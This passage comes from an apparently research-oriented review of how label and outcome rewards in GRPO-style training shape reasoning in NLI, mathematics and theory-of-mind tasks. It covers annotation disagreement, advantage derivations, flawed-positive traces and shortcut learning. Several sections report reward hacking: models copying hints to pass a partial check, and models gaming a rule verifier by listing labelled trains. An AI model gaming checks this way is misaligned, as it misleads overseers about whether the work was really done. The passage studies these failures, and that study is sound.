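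Kalouli and colleagues offer a different explanation for much of this disagreement. They studied SICK, a dataset of almost 10,000 sentence pairs made from picture captions, and concluded that conflicting labels often come from a clash between logic and common sense, not necessarily from uncertainty. For the premise "The woman is cutting a tomato" and the hypothesis "The woman is slicing a tomato", a logician would choose neutral because the woman might be cutting the tomato into squares, but most people would probably choose entailment. Kalouli and colleagues first tried to resolve such conflicts with more detailed guidelines, but concluded that no guidelines could remove all the disagreement. They therefore propose annotating strict logic and common sense separately, and allowing for a range of opinions in the common-sense annotation.

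Their proposal would help with the ferry captain, where a strict reader and a casual one might label the same claim differently. It would help less with the dethorning tool, because two equally strict readers can disagree about what "isn't needed" means. A poll of a hundred readers would show which meaning is more common, but not that the minority reasoned badly. They may have drawn a valid conclusion about a different claim, which a label reward does not distinguish from bad reasoning.

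### Permission and obligation in language models

Ozeki and colleagues tested how five language models from 2024 handle inferences of this type. They wrote templates for eleven patterns of inference about obligation and permission, and filled them in to make 640 problems. For most patterns, a third of the problems fit common sense, a third go against it, and a third use made-up words, so that a model can't rely on what it knows about the subject. The models had to decide whether each problem's hypothesis follows from its premise.

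Four of the patterns are especially relevant. The table gives the percentage of problems the models answered correctly without examples or written reasoning. Each pattern has 60 problems.

| Inference | Valid? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Phi-4, 14 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may leave it undone → you don't have to do it | Yes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 77 | 98 |
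| You don't have to do it → you may not do it | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| You may leave it undone → you must leave it undone | No | 100 | 100 | 70 | 67 | 47 |
| You must do it → you may do it | Yes | 57 | 38 | 82 | 68 | 38 |

The first pattern is closest to the inference from "optional" to "not required", and four of the five models almost always accepted it. The third resembles the inference from "optional" to "must not be used", which is invalid on any reading. Three of the models accepted this third pattern in at least 30% of cases. So some models do make invalid inferences about optional acts, but these look quite different from the inference in the rose trace.

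Asking models to write out their reasoning did not improve their scores on the first pattern. GPT-4o's score fell from 100% to 95%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's fell from 98% to 93%. The smallest model's score fell to 60%, though it also did worse on most of the other valid patterns. So a model that writes out its reasoning can still reject a valid inference about permission. The untrained model did this with the roses, if "isn't needed" means "not required".

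The models did surprisingly badly on the last pattern, in which an obligation implies a permission. Ozeki and colleagues trace many of these errors to wording. One of their problems has the premise "You must take care of your health" and the hypothesis "You can choose to take care of your health". They intended "can choose to" to express permission, so they expected the answer "valid". GPT-4o rejected the inference on the grounds that the hypothesis makes taking care of your health optional, which is arguably the more natural reading. As with the roses, the apparent logical error may come from a different reading of a few words.

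Wording of this kind probably doesn't explain all the errors. "Can choose to" is one of five permission phrases the researchers list. If the phrases were equally common, it would appear in 12 of the 60 problems, but GPT-4o got 26 wrong. The other phrases may have a weaker version of the same effect, since telling people they are allowed to do something often suggests that they don't have to. Some of the errors may be plain failures of reasoning.

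When the prompt included one solved problem for each pattern, GPT-4o's score on the last pattern rose from 57% to 82%, and its score on all the normative problems rose from 84% to 97%. The examples may have shown GPT-4o which sense of the words the researchers had in mind. Ozeki and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may also have matched the surface form of the examples without reasoning any better. A higher score after training on gold labels could have the same explanations.

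The choice between "may" and "must" can also affect models' answers in other ways. Wang and Shi gave models yes-or-no questions about simple arguments, and changed only whether the statements were about what is possible, what is certain or what is the case. The models leaned towards "yes" for statements about possibility and "no" for statements about certainty. These arguments did not involve permission, so the result may not carry over to "optional", but it is a reason to be careful about treating a correct answer to one such item as evidence that a model understood it.

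Neither experiment tested the models that Miralles-González and colleagues trained, and newer systems may do much better.

### What a charge of invalidity requires

Before calling an inference invalid, a critic has to say what the hypothesis means, preferably by restating it unambiguously, for example as "you don't have to use the tool" or "the tool is never useful." The critic also has to say what background knowledge the inference may use, and whether the conclusion must be true whenever the premise is true or whether a typical reader only has to be justified in believing it. These choices should stay the same across items unless there is a reason to change them.

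The critic then has to apply them to the steps the model wrote. Here the trained model wrote "not strictly necessary", which suggests that it took "isn't needed" to mean "not required". On that reading its inference is valid, and the example doesn't show that training with a label reward taught the model to reason badly. However, the wording of a single trace is limited evidence of how a model interprets a phrase. A better test would be to give the trained model each of the four hypotheses separately and check whether it also accepts the ones that don't follow.

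## How a label reward selects among traces

A label reward would have affected the inference about the dethorning tool the same way whether or not the inference is valid. The reward's effect on a kind of reasoning depends on how often that reasoning ends in the gold label, compared with whatever else the model might have written.

### One group of four

Take the earlier item about heights, where "Tom is taller than Ana, and Ana is taller than Raj" entails "Tom is taller than Raj". Suppose the model samples these four responses:

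| Trace | Label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is taller than Ana and Ana is taller than Raj, so Tom is taller than Raj | Entailment | 1 | +0.5 |
| The premise names Tom first, so Tom is the tallest | Entailment | 1 | +0.5 |
| The premise never compares Tom with Raj, so nothing follows | Neutral | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tom is taller than Ana and Ana is taller than Raj, so Tom is taller than Raj | Neutral | 0 | −0.5 |

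Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 gives each "entailment" response an advantage of +0.5 and each "neutral" response −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, would change these to +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training reinforces the remark about Tom being named first as strongly as the valid argument in the first row. It also discourages the same valid argument in the last row, where the model followed it with the wrong label.

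To predict whether a label reward favours sound reasoning, we need averages over many responses, because a single group doesn't determine what the model will learn. The rule about names gives the wrong label when a premise lists people in a different order, and then it earns a negative advantage. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) makes this point about agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Flawed actions also appear in failed attempts, often more frequently than in successful ones, so the total feedback on them should be negative.

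### When correct traces earn more

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, worked out these averages for GRPO. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, which they define as one that is logically accurate and complete. Let $a$ be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and $b$ the chance of a right answer after an incorrect one. The mean reward is then

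$$\mu = pa + (1-p)b$$

A correct trace earns $a$ on average, which differs from the mean by $a - \mu = (1-p)(a-b)$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, gives the expected advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

If $a$ is greater than $b$, correct traces have a positive advantage on average and incorrect traces have a negative one, even though the reward depends only on the label. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes correct traces steadily more likely.

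Their theorem assumes that $a$ exceeds $b$, which they call logical coherence and attribute to the logical habits that a model picks up from its original training text. It also assumes that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable, and that its rewards are not all the same. Miralles-González and colleagues used groups of only four, but without the division by $\sigma$, the expected advantage in a group of that size is exactly three quarters of $(1-p)(a-b)$, so a small group shrinks the advantage without changing its sign.

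The assumption about $a$ and $b$ is much more important. If a model's label doesn't depend on its trace, $a$ and $b$ are equal, and the reward favours neither kind of trace. If $b$ is greater than $a$, the signs reverse. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that a bias from the original training may be wrong but happen to produce right answers, and that GRPO could then reinforce it.

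### Three illustrative cases

The table applies the theorem to three made-up cases. In each, half of the model's traces are correct ($p = 0.5$).

| Illustrative case | $a$ | $b$ | Expected advantage of a correct trace | Share of rewarded traces that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer, such as a number | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 5% |
| Three labels | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 31% |
| Three labels, gold label favours an invalid step | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.44 | 64% |

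In the second row, for example, the mean reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the standard deviation is 0.477. The expected advantage for a correct trace is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.477, or about 0.52. Incorrect traces with the right label make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of all responses, which is 31% of the 0.65 that receive a reward.

The first two rows differ only in how easily a bad argument reaches the right answer. An arithmetic mistake rarely produces the right number, but bad reasoning about an NLI item is more likely to end in the right label because there are only three. Correct traces have a smaller advantage in the second row, and nearly a third of the reinforced traces are incorrect.

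In the third row, training selects against correct reasoning. The ferry captain item could belong there, since the more careful answer gets no reward. The optional tool item is harder to place, because it belongs there only if "isn't needed" means that the tool is never useful. The theorem assumes that traces are already divided into correct and incorrect, so it can't settle which reading is right.

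How plausible is a value of 0.9 for $b$? Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, break $b$ into two parts for a question with $n$ options:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite its flawed reasoning. Pure guessing among three labels gives a $b$ of one third, so a $b$ of 0.4 requires only a slight lean towards the gold label. A $b$ of 0.9 requires a $\lambda$ of 0.15 or less, so the model's bad arguments must nearly always lead to the gold label. A habit that the annotators share could produce the third case, which random guessing can't.

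Guo and colleagues also found that the number of options can matter less than how tempting the wrong ones are. They cut exam questions down to two options and trained Qwen2-7B on them with GRPO. Test accuracy reached 47% when the wrong option was the one the model found most tempting and 40% when it was the least tempting, although a guess succeeds half the time in both training sets. A tempting wrong option lowers $s$ because flawed reasoning then tends to end in a wrong answer. In NLI the options are always the same three labels, so a dataset's builders can't add more tempting wrong ones, but "neutral" will be more tempting on some items than on others. These results cover only the model's answers, so they don't show whether its arguments improved.

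### Do correct traces win in practice?

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction on competition mathematics. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is right. They proposed a stricter one, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if its trace is also correct ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a trace). If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses have both a correct trace and a right answer, then

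$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version that other researchers had trained with outcome rewards. On Pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one as $K$ grew, then overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on two sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for every $K$ up to 1,024. Many of the original model's right answers therefore came with bad arguments, and outcome training produced a model that reasoned correctly more often.

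This is the best evidence that an outcome reward can improve reasoning, but it comes from tasks where $b$ should be low, since the answers are numbers. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a third, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the traces. They ran it several times on each trace and checked some verdicts by hand, but concede that it makes mistakes.

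They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the traces throughout. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct traces rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. Once nearly every answer to a question is right, the rewards in a group hardly vary, so further training does little to remove the remaining flawed reasoning.

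Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *FAPO*. They call a response a flawed positive if its answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. In three models they examined before further training, flawed positives made up 20 to 40% of the responses with right answers. These were mathematics questions too, so the 5% in the first illustrative case may be far too low. When they then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

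Accuracy and the share of correct traces can both improve while the share of right answers that come from incorrect traces stays the same. Suppose training makes all rewarded responses more likely in the same proportion until no others remain. In the three-label case, every label would then be right, and correct traces would increase, as the theorem predicts, from 50% to 69% of all responses. The other 31% would still be incorrect traces that reach the right label.

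Ding and colleagues' figures also depend on a judge, a 32-billion-parameter model. Many of the other models they tested as judges were too critical, objecting to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Still, the flawed positives seem to have affected training, because when the researchers penalised them like wrong answers, the model eventually did better on AIME problems, though it improved more slowly at first. They infer that flawed arguments help the model early on, when it can't yet produce sound ones, and hinder it later.

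A third experiment appears to show that GRPO can undo bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 1-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions to school mathematics problems. They had inserted errors, such as a wrong operation or a skipped step, into 10% to 100% of the solutions. In one set of conditions, they kept the incorrect working but restored the right final answer, so that these solutions resembled shortcut inferences.

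After imitation alone, the model's accuracy averaged 44% with clean solutions and 14% when all the solutions were corrupt. GRPO then brought it to about 60% in both cases. Even the worst corrupted condition finished within two percentage points of the clean one. (These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right.)

The recovery is impressive, but Misra and colleagues scored only the final answers, so the scores don't show whether the models that had imitated incorrect working followed by right answers stopped writing incorrect working. Incorrect working seldom gives the right number, though, so a model that solves many of these problems is probably doing much of the working correctly. This inference would be weaker for a task with three labels, where $b$ is higher.

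### When a positive advantage is not enough

Wen and colleagues argue that correct traces become more likely because their average advantage is positive. This inference can fail because all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of others.

Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The model started from a mixture of correct responses, copied hints and responses that failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

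In the theorem's terms, $a$ was 1 because the check accepted every correct response, and $b$ was below 1 as long as the check rejected any responses. Correct responses therefore had a positive average advantage, but they still almost disappeared. This is probably because copying the hint is one simple behavior that works on every prompt, while a correct response requires the model to apply the rules to each prompt separately. Reinforcing a copied answer on one prompt makes copying more likely on all the others.

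Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this to happen. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are errors. For correct responses $G$, accepted errors $H$ and rejected responses $N$, let $\bar{s}$ be the change in parameters that would raise that group's log-probability fastest. Then $u = \bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N$ is the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones, and $v = \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G$ is the change that favours errors over correct responses. In an idealised version of training with very small, exact updates, $q$ rises exactly when

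$$u \cdot v + q\,\lVert v \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when $u$ and $v$ point in broadly the same direction, so that a step towards correct responses is an even bigger step towards errors. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so errors that are already common can reinforce themselves. In a simple simulated decision task, correctness improved along with reward when errors started as 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%. Those thresholds are specific to the simulation and wouldn't carry over to a language model, but they suggest that a starting share like the 31% in the three-label case could matter.

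*Gradient Coupling* describes a similar puzzle, in which some flawed actions persist or become more frequent during training even though they should receive negative feedback overall. After GRPO, for instance, an agent repeated certain useless actions more consistently than before.

These experiments concern wrong outputs and useless actions, not invalid steps that precede a correct label. The mathematics applies equally to invalid steps if "correct" refers to the trace. However, the condition depends on how similar the updates for valid and invalid NLI arguments are, which we can't determine from these experiments.

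### Training only on missed items

Miralles-González and colleagues excluded easy items by training only on those that their smallest model had got wrong. This filter keeps items that the model missed because it reasoned badly, but it also keeps items that the model reasoned about well and missed because the gold label is debatable.

Suppose that 10% of a dataset's items have a gold label that favours an invalid step, as in the third illustrative case, and that the rest are like the second case. If the starting model writes a correct trace 90% of the time, it will mislabel 15% of the ordinary items and 46% of the troublesome ones. The troublesome items will therefore make up about 25% of the selected set instead of 10%.

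This depends on the model already reasoning well. With the same values of $a$ and $b$, a model that writes correct traces only half the time would miss the ordinary items slightly more often than the troublesome ones, because its bad arguments would often reach the gold label on the troublesome ones. The two miss rates are equal when about 56% of traces are correct. The better the starting model reasons, the more the selection favours items on which good reasoning misses the gold label.

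Selection could also do harm when the labels are correct. If a model writes a correct trace only one time in ten on a hard item, with $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.4, 80% of the rewarded traces will be incorrect. Correct traces still have the higher average advantage, but the model produces few of them. Ding and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern, with flawed positives most common on the questions that a model rarely answered correctly.

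In the ferry captain example, three of four traces might distinguish manslaughter from murder and answer "neutral", while the fourth equates the two and answers "entailment". Because the gold label is entailment, the fourth trace would have an advantage of +0.75 and the three better ones −0.25 each. If all four had answered "neutral", the model would have learned nothing from the item, so a doubtful label does damage only when at least one trace gives that label.

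ANLI's collection method may have a similar effect, since its annotators were trying to write hypotheses that a model would get wrong. Another person had to check those items, which should remove many outright mistakes, but a checker who shared the annotator's loose reading would accept the resulting label. Nobody has published a count of debatable labels among the items that Miralles-González and colleagues selected. Rechecking a few hundred of those labels and an equal number from the rest of ANLI would show whether debatable labels are more common among the selected items.

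### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Wrong labels do far more harm when they follow a pattern than when they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses a reward that is sometimes wrong by chance. Its result has the same form as the theorem above and depends on the probability of rewarding a good response minus the probability of rewarding a bad one. As long as this difference is positive, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends up.

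Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of systematic reward errors, which depend on the question or on what the model writes. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals. Because the right answers were known, the researchers could insert errors into the reward and still measure true accuracy. With a clean reward, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

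| Error in the reward | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at a rate of 20% or 50% | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

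The two keywords had different effects because the models associated them with different behaviour. A model used "Certainly" by adding the word to a mostly sound calculation, but it used "python" by writing code and then making up the output instead of calculating.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would have under an error-free reward. Common patterns led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before causing harm.

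The reward's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final performance. When the researchers narrowed the band of acceptable answers to one side of the right number, the reward's error rate was lower at the start, but the models ended up worse than with the full band. They had probably learned to overestimate or underestimate.

Accidental misclicks add roughly random error to the labels, but annotators who consistently accept "suspected murderer" for someone facing a manslaughter charge add systematic error, which a model can learn to exploit. The closest match in the table is the reward that accepted nearly correct numbers. By analogy, a model trained on lenient labels might learn to make nearly valid inferences and then stop improving because they already earn the full reward. It is hard to say whether the effect would be worse than a plateau, because a lenient NLI label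 both rewards the loose argument and rejects the strict one, whereas Egashira and colleagues introduced wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections in separate runs.

They also tried alternating the faulty reward with a perfect one. Using the perfect reward once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work. For NLI, the equivalent of a perfect reward would be labels that careful readers had checked against a stated standard.

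### Does an outcome reward lead inevitably to shortcuts?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue for a much stronger claim than any of these experiments support in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (ACL 2026). They present a mathematical bound on how well a model trained with outcome rewards can do on unfamiliar data, and say that more data of the same kind can't improve it. This result depends mostly on the paper's assumptions.

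The argument divides the input into a reasoning feature $C$, which determines the right answer, and a shortcut feature $S$, which merely goes along with it in the training data. It then assumes that, on the training data, the reward $R$ is independent of $C$ once $S$ is known:

$$R \perp C \mid S$$

The assumption means that a model that already uses the shortcut would gain no reward by also reasoning. The known NLI shortcuts aren't that accurate. A classifier that used only the hypothesis labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, so a model that also reads the premise could earn much more reward. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer on 89% of the relevant MultiNLI training examples, so a model could still earn more reward by recognizing the 11% where the rule fails. Chen and colleagues allow for an approximate version of the assumption, but the weaker the shortcut, the less their conclusion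 follows.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning. They measure difficulty by the number of examples a model would need if it started with random parameters, but label training starts with a model that has already learned a great deal from text. The Qwen model that scored 94% on the lexical overlap part of HANS before label training may have had little left to learn about such sentences, in which case reasoning could have been the easier option. Chen and colleagues accept that their result weakens when the difference in difficulty is small.

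The bound itself is

$$\text{expected error on unfamiliar data} \;\geq\; (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the share of possible problems on which the shortcut agrees with sound reasoning, and $\delta$ is the smallest average loss on the rest. The size of the training set doesn't appear in it. But the proof begins by supposing that the model's prediction depends only on $S$. A model that uses nothing but a shortcut will of course fail where the shortcut fails, however much data it has had. The bound doesn't show that an outcome reward produces such a model. That part of the case rests on the two earlier assumptions and on a general tendency of training to prefer simple solutions.

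The experiment in the same paper has a related gap. Chen and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic in 472 mathematics problems, for instance by putting addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with an outcome reward scored 79% on the original problems and 44% on the altered ones. With rewards for individual steps, it scored 81% and 73%. The difference also appeared in two other small models. But the "shortcut" here is ordinary arithmetic, which the model knew before any reward. The comparison doesn't include the model before this training, so the outcome reward may have strengthened the habit or simply left it unchanged.

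## Which shortcuts the training data offer, and when models learn them

A model is most likely to learn a shortcut that predicts the label well, is easy to detect in the input, and rarely fails in the training data. The heuristics that HANS tests for had all these properties. For instance, exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic made up less than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training set.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

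*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of these conditions under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10, and the model earned reward for a positive continuation if the rating was above 6 and for a negative one otherwise. The rating was therefore the target feature, the one that determined the right behaviour. The researchers also put the word "review" after the high ratings, so a model could ignore the number and look for the word.

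They then varied the share $p$ of training prompts that contradicted the shortcut by containing the word "review" but having a low rating. They split the other prompts evenly between those with both the word and a high rating and those with neither, so the shortcut gave the right answer on a share $1-p$ of the training set.

The researchers also measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature, which they call extractability. They trained a classifier to recognise the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the classifier and the correct labels. A feature that needs fewer bits is more extractable.

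When no training prompt contradicted the shortcut, models relied on the target more in tasks where it was the easier feature to extract. With the most extractable target, they handled counterexamples to the shortcut well even without seeing any in training. For models to do the same in three tasks with harder targets, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. The rating task required 5%, so models still relied on the shortcut there when it was 99% accurate in training.

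Counterexamples can also make a model worse on some prompts. In the task with the hardest target, a model trained on many counterexamples learned to ignore the shortcut, but its reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both the shortcut and the target. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to act as if the target were never there. When half the prompts are counterexamples, the target is absent from 75% of the training set, so a model that always writes negative text is right 75% of the time.

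These percentages won't apply directly to NLI. GPT-2 wrote no reasoning, the reward came from a sentiment classifier rather than gold labels, and each task had only one shortcut. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. Still, the experiment shows that we can't predict from a shortcut's accuracy alone whether a model will learn it, because that also depends on how hard the alternative is.

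### When a spurious pattern does little harm

Even a strong correlation doesn't always damage a model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant patterns to either 10% or 90% of the training data for three kinds of task: answering questions about a document, school mathematics, and following instructions such as a length limit. They trained 162 models in total, using nine datasets and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning, and others by comparing good responses with bad ones, using DPO or KTO.

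Raising the share of affected data from 10% to 90% sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes made little difference. Accuracy fell most clearly on document questions where every preferred answer in the affected data was "no answer". In mathematics, it mostly stayed level or rose slightly. On document questions with an irrelevant word or date in the correct answers, supervised fine-tuning often scored 40 to 48%, compared with 30 to 34% for DPO and KTO, but DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning in mathematics.

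The damage is probably uneven because only some of these patterns let the model skip the task. A model that always replies "no answer" doesn't need to read the document. In one mathematics condition, by contrast, all the correct answers lay between 1 and 5, but the researchers produced some of these by telling the model to divide its result by 20, so it still had to calculate the result. A model that puts the word "number" in its solution can also still do the arithmetic properly.

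This study didn't include reinforcement learning with a label reward, so it can't show how that method would compare. But the distinction matters for NLI, where the label is the whole answer, so a model can use any cue that predicts the label instead of comparing the two sentences.

### Stories about what people believe

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts of this kind in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical story, Sophie sees an onion in a box and leaves the room, and then Frank moves the onion. If a question asks where Sophie thinks the onion is, the right answer is the box, because she didn't see Frank move it. Harder questions nest one belief inside another, for example by asking where Frank thinks Sophie thinks the onion is.

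A model can answer many questions in the ExploreToM dataset without considering anyone's beliefs. If a question asks about a room and the story mentions or emphasises only one, that room is the answer 98% of the time. This rule covers 58% of the dataset. The remaining questions ask about containers, and naming the last container mentioned is correct 72% of the time. Together the two rules score 87%, and a third rule for questions about the beginning of the story raises this to 91%.

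The researchers found such rules by showing a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asking it to propose shortcuts. They turned each proposal into a short program $h$ and tested it on other questions from the dataset. If $A(h)$ is the program's accuracy and $A_0$ is the accuracy of guessing at random or always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher, they flagged the dataset when

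$$A(h) - A_0 \geq 0.2$$

and the difference was statistically significant. They also checked whether simple features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story, gave away the correct option. For $m$ features $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ and correctness labels $Y$, the score is

$$S_{\text{lex}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{I(Z_j;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $I(Z_j;Y)$ is the information that a feature carries about the label and $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without it. A score of 0 means that the features reveal nothing and 1 means that each reveals everything. The researchers flagged datasets that scored 0.15 or more.

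Four of the eight datasets failed the audit. In one of them, FANToM, if one of two options contained "does not provide", the other was always correct. Zhong and colleagues did their main training on the four datasets that passed, rather than repairing the flawed ones. They call these four shortcut-free, which is a little too strong, since a dataset could pass the audit even if a simple rule beat guessing by 15 points. They also acknowledge that they may have missed some shortcuts.

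To see how the shortcuts affect a model, they trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and another dataset, Hi-ToM. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded right answers. When the model had to write its reasoning, they also rewarded the correct format. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training on ExploreToM | 3 billion, ExploreToM | 3 billion, Hi-ToM | 7 billion, ExploreToM | 7 billion, Hi-ToM |
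|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised, answers only | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |

Every method raised accuracy on ExploreToM above 90% and lowered the model's Hi-ToM score by 6 to 10 points. Since supervised training caused the same drop, the reward isn't the only possible cause. After training, the larger model had almost no advantage on ExploreToM, and writing out reasoning didn't help. Both results are what one would expect if simple rules were enough to answer the questions.

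Training on OpenToM, one of the datasets that passed, gave very different results. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with reasoning reached 89% on OpenToM, ten points more than the version trained without reasoning. Training with reasoning also raised the model's accuracy from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, another dataset that passed, and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. Supervised training on OpenToM lowered accuracy on ToMATO to 56.8% and raised it on ExploreToM only to 63.5%. So rewarding the final answer can also improve accuracy on other datasets.

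The comparison is imperfect because OpenToM and ExploreToM differ in more than their shortcuts, for example in their questions. Hi-ToM also failed the audit, because one rule about where the object was when a particular character left scores 95% on it. A drop on Hi-ToM still means more wrong answers, but it could partly reflect a conflict between its shortcuts and those in the training data. Training on ExploreToM with and without its shortcuts would isolate their effect.

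### True to the story, but badly argued

Zhong and colleagues also had language models rate the traces out of 10 for logical consistency and faithfulness. A logically consistent trace was coherent and free of contradictions. Faithfulness here meant that the trace stuck to the story without inventing events, not that it reflected how the model reached its answer.

| Training and test data | Consistency, before → after | Faithfulness to the story, before → after |
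|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | 4.5 → 1.0 | 3.2 → 9.8 |
| OpenToM | 4.2 → 8.3 | 2.2 → 9.4 |
| ToMATO | 5.4 → 8.8 | 4.1 → 9.5 |

After training on ExploreToM, the model's traces were almost perfectly faithful to the story but contained hardly any logic. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model using a shortcut needs only a few words and doesn't need to invent anything. Suppose Frank puts the onion in a basket and a model writes, "The onion is now in the basket, so Sophie thinks it is in the basket." The statement about the onion is true, but the conclusion about Sophie doesn't follow. A model that tries to work out what everyone saw has more chances to invent an event, so it may get a lower faithfulness score even when it makes a better attempt at reasoning.

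In one published example, a model trained on Hi-ToM writes in its trace that Jack stayed in the room after the beans were moved to a red envelope, so he would think they were there. It then concludes that Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are there, without ever considering what Nathan or Emma saw.

The consistency score of 1.0 doesn't necessarily mean that the traces contradict themselves, because a one-line trace may contain no contradictions. The judges probably marked such traces down for missing steps. Someone who checked only whether each statement matched the story would have concluded that training on ExploreToM had greatly improved the model's reasoning.

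### Reproducing the labels without finding the rule

In the ExploreToM experiments, a model had to find a pattern that gave away the answer. Moya and colleagues cite *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which studies a task where the prompt itself contains the labels. Models received descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and others westbound, and were asked for a general rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "A train is eastbound if it has a red car."

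A program checks the answer by applying it to the trains in the prompt, so it also accepts "Train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound", which labels both trains correctly but contains no rule that could classify a third. Some models made the list look like a rule by writing that a train is eastbound if it has one of several individually named cars. Each named car belongs to a particular train, so this still only lists the eastbound trains.

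Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the check but failed after they renamed all the trains and cars. Each model answered 1,000 tasks spanning four levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks: real rule found | Hardest 250 tasks: shortcuts | All 1,000 tasks: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
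| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1, 32 billion | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

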